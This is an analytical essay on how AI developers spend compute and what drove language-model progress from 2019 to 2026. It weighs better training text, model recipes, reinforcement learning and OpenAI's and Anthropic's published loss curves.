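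AI laboratories use most of their research computing power for work other than the final training of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers, over roughly the following year. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic text, models that were never released and other research. For example, a developer may test a new way of filtering text dozens of times on the same corpus, and many of those tests will produce nothing useful.

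Customers use a lot of computing power as well. Combining Denain and Wu's estimate with press reports that Epoch AI collected gives this rough division for OpenAI in 2024:

| Use of computing power | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments and other research and development | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Running models for users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

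These are shares of spending. Denain and Wu note that experiments often leave chips idle while researchers fix faults or wait for the next run, so final training runs probably account for a larger share of the computing operations than of the spending. The division may also have changed since 2024, because OpenAI's spending has grown so much. Epoch AI puts the company's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

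Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. That estimate covers chips for every purpose and every company. OpenAI was using only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The growth in chips therefore doesn't measure growth in pretraining or in demand for scraped text.

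Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Companies kept building data centres anyway. Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again with GPT-6, partly because so much more capacity had become available.

Developers haven't used reinforcement learning as a reason to pretrain on less text, though. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, over twice as many as the base model behind DeepSeek-R1. Xiaomi used 30 trillion for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model and 48 trillion for the smaller one, including images, video and audio. Token counts can include repeated or model-written text, so these figures don't show that either company doubled its scraping. But the developers who have invested most openly in trial and error still want very large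 corpora to start from.

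## Two measurements of what drove progress from 2019 to 2026

DeepSeek and Xiaomi expanded both their reinforcement learning and their pretraining corpora, so their reports don't show how much each contributed to progress. Two sets of measurements from autumn 2026 provide better evidence. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models to separate the effects of better training text and better model design between 2019 and 2025. OpenAI published the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5. The loss barely improved for almost three years, then fell quickly in 2026.

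### Old recipes with new text

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe (the model's design and training settings) and a public corpus from each year. The recipes run from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo 2's in 2025. The corpora run from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a filtered selection from crawls of the whole web. They trained new models on combinations of recipe and corpus to see what a model with a 2019 design learns from 2025 text, and vice versa.

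They couldn't compare these models by loss, because a model trained on pages linked from Reddit has an advantage in predicting more such pages. They used OLMES instead, a group of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. The scores below are invented to show how the comparison works:

| | 2019 corpus | 2025 corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 40 | 48 |
| 2025 recipe | 44 | 52 |

Moving across a row changes only the corpus, and moving down a column changes only the recipe. In this example, the new corpus adds 8 points with either recipe, and the new recipe adds 4 points with either corpus. Patel and Han's actual scores were close to this pattern. A formula that just adds one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explains 88% of the variation in those scores, so a better corpus helped about as much with an old recipe as with a new one.

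Patel and Han then expressed the gains in terms of the computing power saved. If the 2019 recipe needs 12 times as much compute to reach a given score with the 2019 corpus as with the 2025 corpus, the new text is a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency. For models trained with 10¹⁹ operations, they put the gain from text at 12.0-fold and the gain from recipes at 3.7-fold.

If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold, or five and a half doublings, with about two-thirds of those doublings coming from text. Over six years, the efficiency gain from text averaged about 51% a year and the gain from recipes about 24%. Both are much slower than the growth in training compute, which roughly tripled every year between GPT-3 and the largest Llama 3 model. Most of the increase in effective computing power therefore came from using more chips for longer.

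The choice of tests may overstate the newer corpora's advantage. UltraFineWeb's text was selected using a model trained to predict which text would improve performance, so the selection partly favored what tests like these measure. The gain might be smaller for abilities that such tests miss.

### Better filtering or a wider crawl?

OpenWebText was probably large enough for these models, although it holds only about 9 billion tokens and newer corpora hold trillions. By the Chinchilla rule, the best use of 10¹⁹ operations is to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, which is less than one pass over OpenWebText. Even a model trained with the same compute on five times as many tokens per parameter would need only about 13 billion tokens, or less than one and a half passes. So the 12-fold gain must come mainly from which text the corpora contain, rather than how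 much.

A wider crawl can still help indirectly, because a filter with trillions of tokens to choose from can be much more selective. Reddit users in effect filtered OpenWebText too, by voting for links, but they could only choose among pages that somebody had posted there. The change from 2019 to 2025 therefore combines a larger pool of pages with a better way of choosing from it, and Patel and Han didn't test the two separately.

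New pages probably contributed little at this scale. In 2020, GPT-3's developers had 410 billion tokens of filtered text from crawls made up to 2019, about 70 times as much as one of these models would need. Applying the filters of 2025 to those archives may have been enough to produce much of the gain. Researchers could check this by applying UltraFineWeb's filter to the 2019 archives alone. If the gain remained, that would be strong evidence against the claim that training needs newly collected text, though not against the claim that it needs the web.

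### Why the gain may not carry over to large models

Patel and Han's largest runs used about a thirty-thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3. They give two reasons why better text might help large models less: a small model has room for few patterns, so poor text wastes much of its capacity, and a large model can learn the useful parts of a lot of mediocre text. Mohri and colleagues similarly found that their larger models, after enough training, did best when trained on unfiltered pages.

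The other reason is that strict filtering leaves too little text. Patel and Han write that developers overtrain some frontier models by as much as a hundredfold. At that ratio, a run of 10²⁷ operations would process about 580 trillion tokens, more than Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate for the whole indexed web. A developer who kept only excellent pages would have to repeat them dozens of times, and Patel and Han cite evidence that repeating pages that many times works less well than adding lower-quality ones.

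The experiment may also understate how much large models gained from better recipes. Many design changes since 2019 keep training stable and within memory limits when developers use far more parameters and chips. Small models that would have trained well without these changes gain little from them. The 12.0 and 3.7 are therefore estimates for small models, and their ratio could be quite different for a frontier model.

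Patel and Han worry that pretraining could slow down if developers run out of text to add, since nobody is producing another body of text as large as the internet and filtering can improve a fixed collection only so far. They didn't test whether model-written text can make up for the shortage.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). He wanted developers to use loss as a shared measure when they agree on safety limits. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own unpublished code, which it had held back from training.

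Pachocki puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. These losses mean that GPT-4 gave the right token a probability of about 40%, as a geometric average, and the mathematics model about 47%.

Most of that improvement is recent. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5. Loss began to fall with GPT-5.3 and was far lower by GPT-6.2.

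METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models, with a bend in February 2026 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The exact ratio depends on how one draws the lines. METR later gave a range of 4 to 10, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

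Steady growth in compute would normally produce the opposite pattern, so something else must explain the bend. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, multiplying compute by five each year removes about a quarter of the remaining avoidable loss, so each year's fall is about a quarter smaller than the last.

### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's products improved a great deal while its loss was flat. Anthropic calculated scores for several OpenAI models on a capability index, which combines results from many tests. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them next to the losses:

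| Model | Base-model loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI made o1 and o3 by giving base models extra training in reasoning, largely through reinforcement learning. The company keeps the details secret, but AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* names GPT-4o among the base models of that period. The nearly identical losses in the table suggest that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 shared a base or had very similar ones. If so, comparing GPT-4o with o3 is close to comparing one base model before and after reinforcement learning, and o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted code much better than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher than it.

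Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's lead to reinforcement learning. Some of the lead also comes from letting the model write out long reasoning before it answers, which takes more computing power per question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that reinforcement learning, reasoning text and the use of more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

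Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

Post-training has also mattered for models that anyone can download. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that when the base model's loss stays the same, the capability scores of downloadable reasoning models rise 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models, with a range of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether he measured loss on code or on web pages, but he thinks it may not apply to the leading commercial models.

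The trend in capability scores did not bend in early 2026 as the trend in loss did. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers gave a tentative explanation on 5 December. They think models also differ in how well they use additional text they write while answering, and that this skill can raise test scores without changing the loss much. If so, OpenAI might have improved mainly this skill in 2024 and 2025 and its base models in 2026, so total progress could look steady even though its source had changed.

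### Anthropic's curve as a check

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's 4 December reply to OpenAI, published the company's own loss record. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the work on OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws. Each company tested its models on its own code, so readers can compare how quickly the losses fell but not the losses themselves.

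Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR attributes part of the difference to the earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A cause that affected the whole industry at once should have sped up both declines about equally, so the size of OpenAI's speedup probably has a lot to do with trouble at OpenAI before 2026.

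The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a sharp drop at the end of Anthropic's curve, for an unreleased model from November. If the drop continues in later models, Anthropic's curve may look more like OpenAI's.

### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

The explanation that best fits the timing is that OpenAI had struggled to train larger models and then solved the problem. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements they couldn't yet use in a large model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, brought together two years of research. In gw's account, OpenAI then used spare computing power for larger runs over the next five or six months. A large run takes three or four months by outside estimates, so there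 would have been time for one.

Computing power alone might account for much of the fall. Epoch AI's rule of a hundredfold increase per GPT generation implies roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, about a thirtieth of the New York Times estimate for GPT-6 Astra. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, 30 times the compute removes about 45% of the avoidable loss. That would lower GPT-4's loss from 0.91 to 0.80 if about 0.24 of it was avoidable and the rest was inherent uncertainty about what a programmer would type next. That split is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI knows the real one, and the formula's constants come from models trained on other text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the fall came from compute.

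Larger runs don't seem to explain Anthropic's progress as well. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. Even 10²⁶ operations is under three times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Anthropic must have got much of its improvement from better text, better designs or more post-training. Its unreleased models may have used more compute.

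Better text could have contributed to progress at OpenAI too. Patel and Han's result makes this a reasonable guess, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mixture as an unglamorous choice that still brings gains. Since OpenAI measures loss on code, adding more code to the mixture would lower the loss even if the model learned nothing more about medicine or history. Training on text from earlier GPT models, which OpenAI reports doing for GPT-6 Astra, could also lower the loss if those models had written some of the test code.

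AI systems may also have sped up research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of research, though he attributes part of the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning. Patel and Han mention an argument by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers would be well suited to improving training data, because they could train small models on different text and compare the results.

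But two observations count against this as the main cause of the bend. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that continued into late 2026, points out that the speed of capability progress doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. Reinforcement learning could explain both. Pachocki writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests he doesn't think it has happened yet.

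The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is also partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase suggests the published figures may not correct for this. If a line of code has a total loss of 9, the average loss per token is 0.90 when the tokeniser splits the line into ten tokens and 1.00 when it splits it into nine. A switch to longer tokens could therefore have hidden some real improvement before 2026 and made the later fall look steeper by comparison. That switch wouldn't explain the fall after GPT-5.2 unless OpenAI changed the tokeniser again.

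OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-back sample is small. An unusually easy sample would lower every model's loss, so it couldn't produce a bend by itself. A narrow sample, however, might exaggerate progress on one kind of code. The fall in loss since GPT-5.2 is probably mostly real, because it is large and covers several models, and Anthropic saw a faster decline on different code, but the sevenfold ratio is much less certain.

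### How much of this came from new web pages?

Neither company published the number of training tokens behind each loss figure, or how many of those tokens came from pages it had scraped since its previous model. OpenAI's training summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't give these token counts either.

GPTBot had been crawling the web since 2023, but OpenAI's loss on code barely changed for most of that time. Newer pages alone were clearly not enough to lower it. But the test contains only OpenAI's code, so it couldn't detect much of what newer pages might teach, such as recent events.

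OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came mostly from post-training, not from base models that were much better at predicting text. In 2026 pretraining began to contribute a lot again. This doesn't by itself show that developers need newly collected text, because larger runs, accumulated research and better use of old archives could each have lowered the loss without it. To test whether new text caused the improvement, OpenAI or Anthropic could train two base models with the same recipe and compute, leave pages collected after 2023 out of one corpus, and compare the models' losses on several kinds of text.
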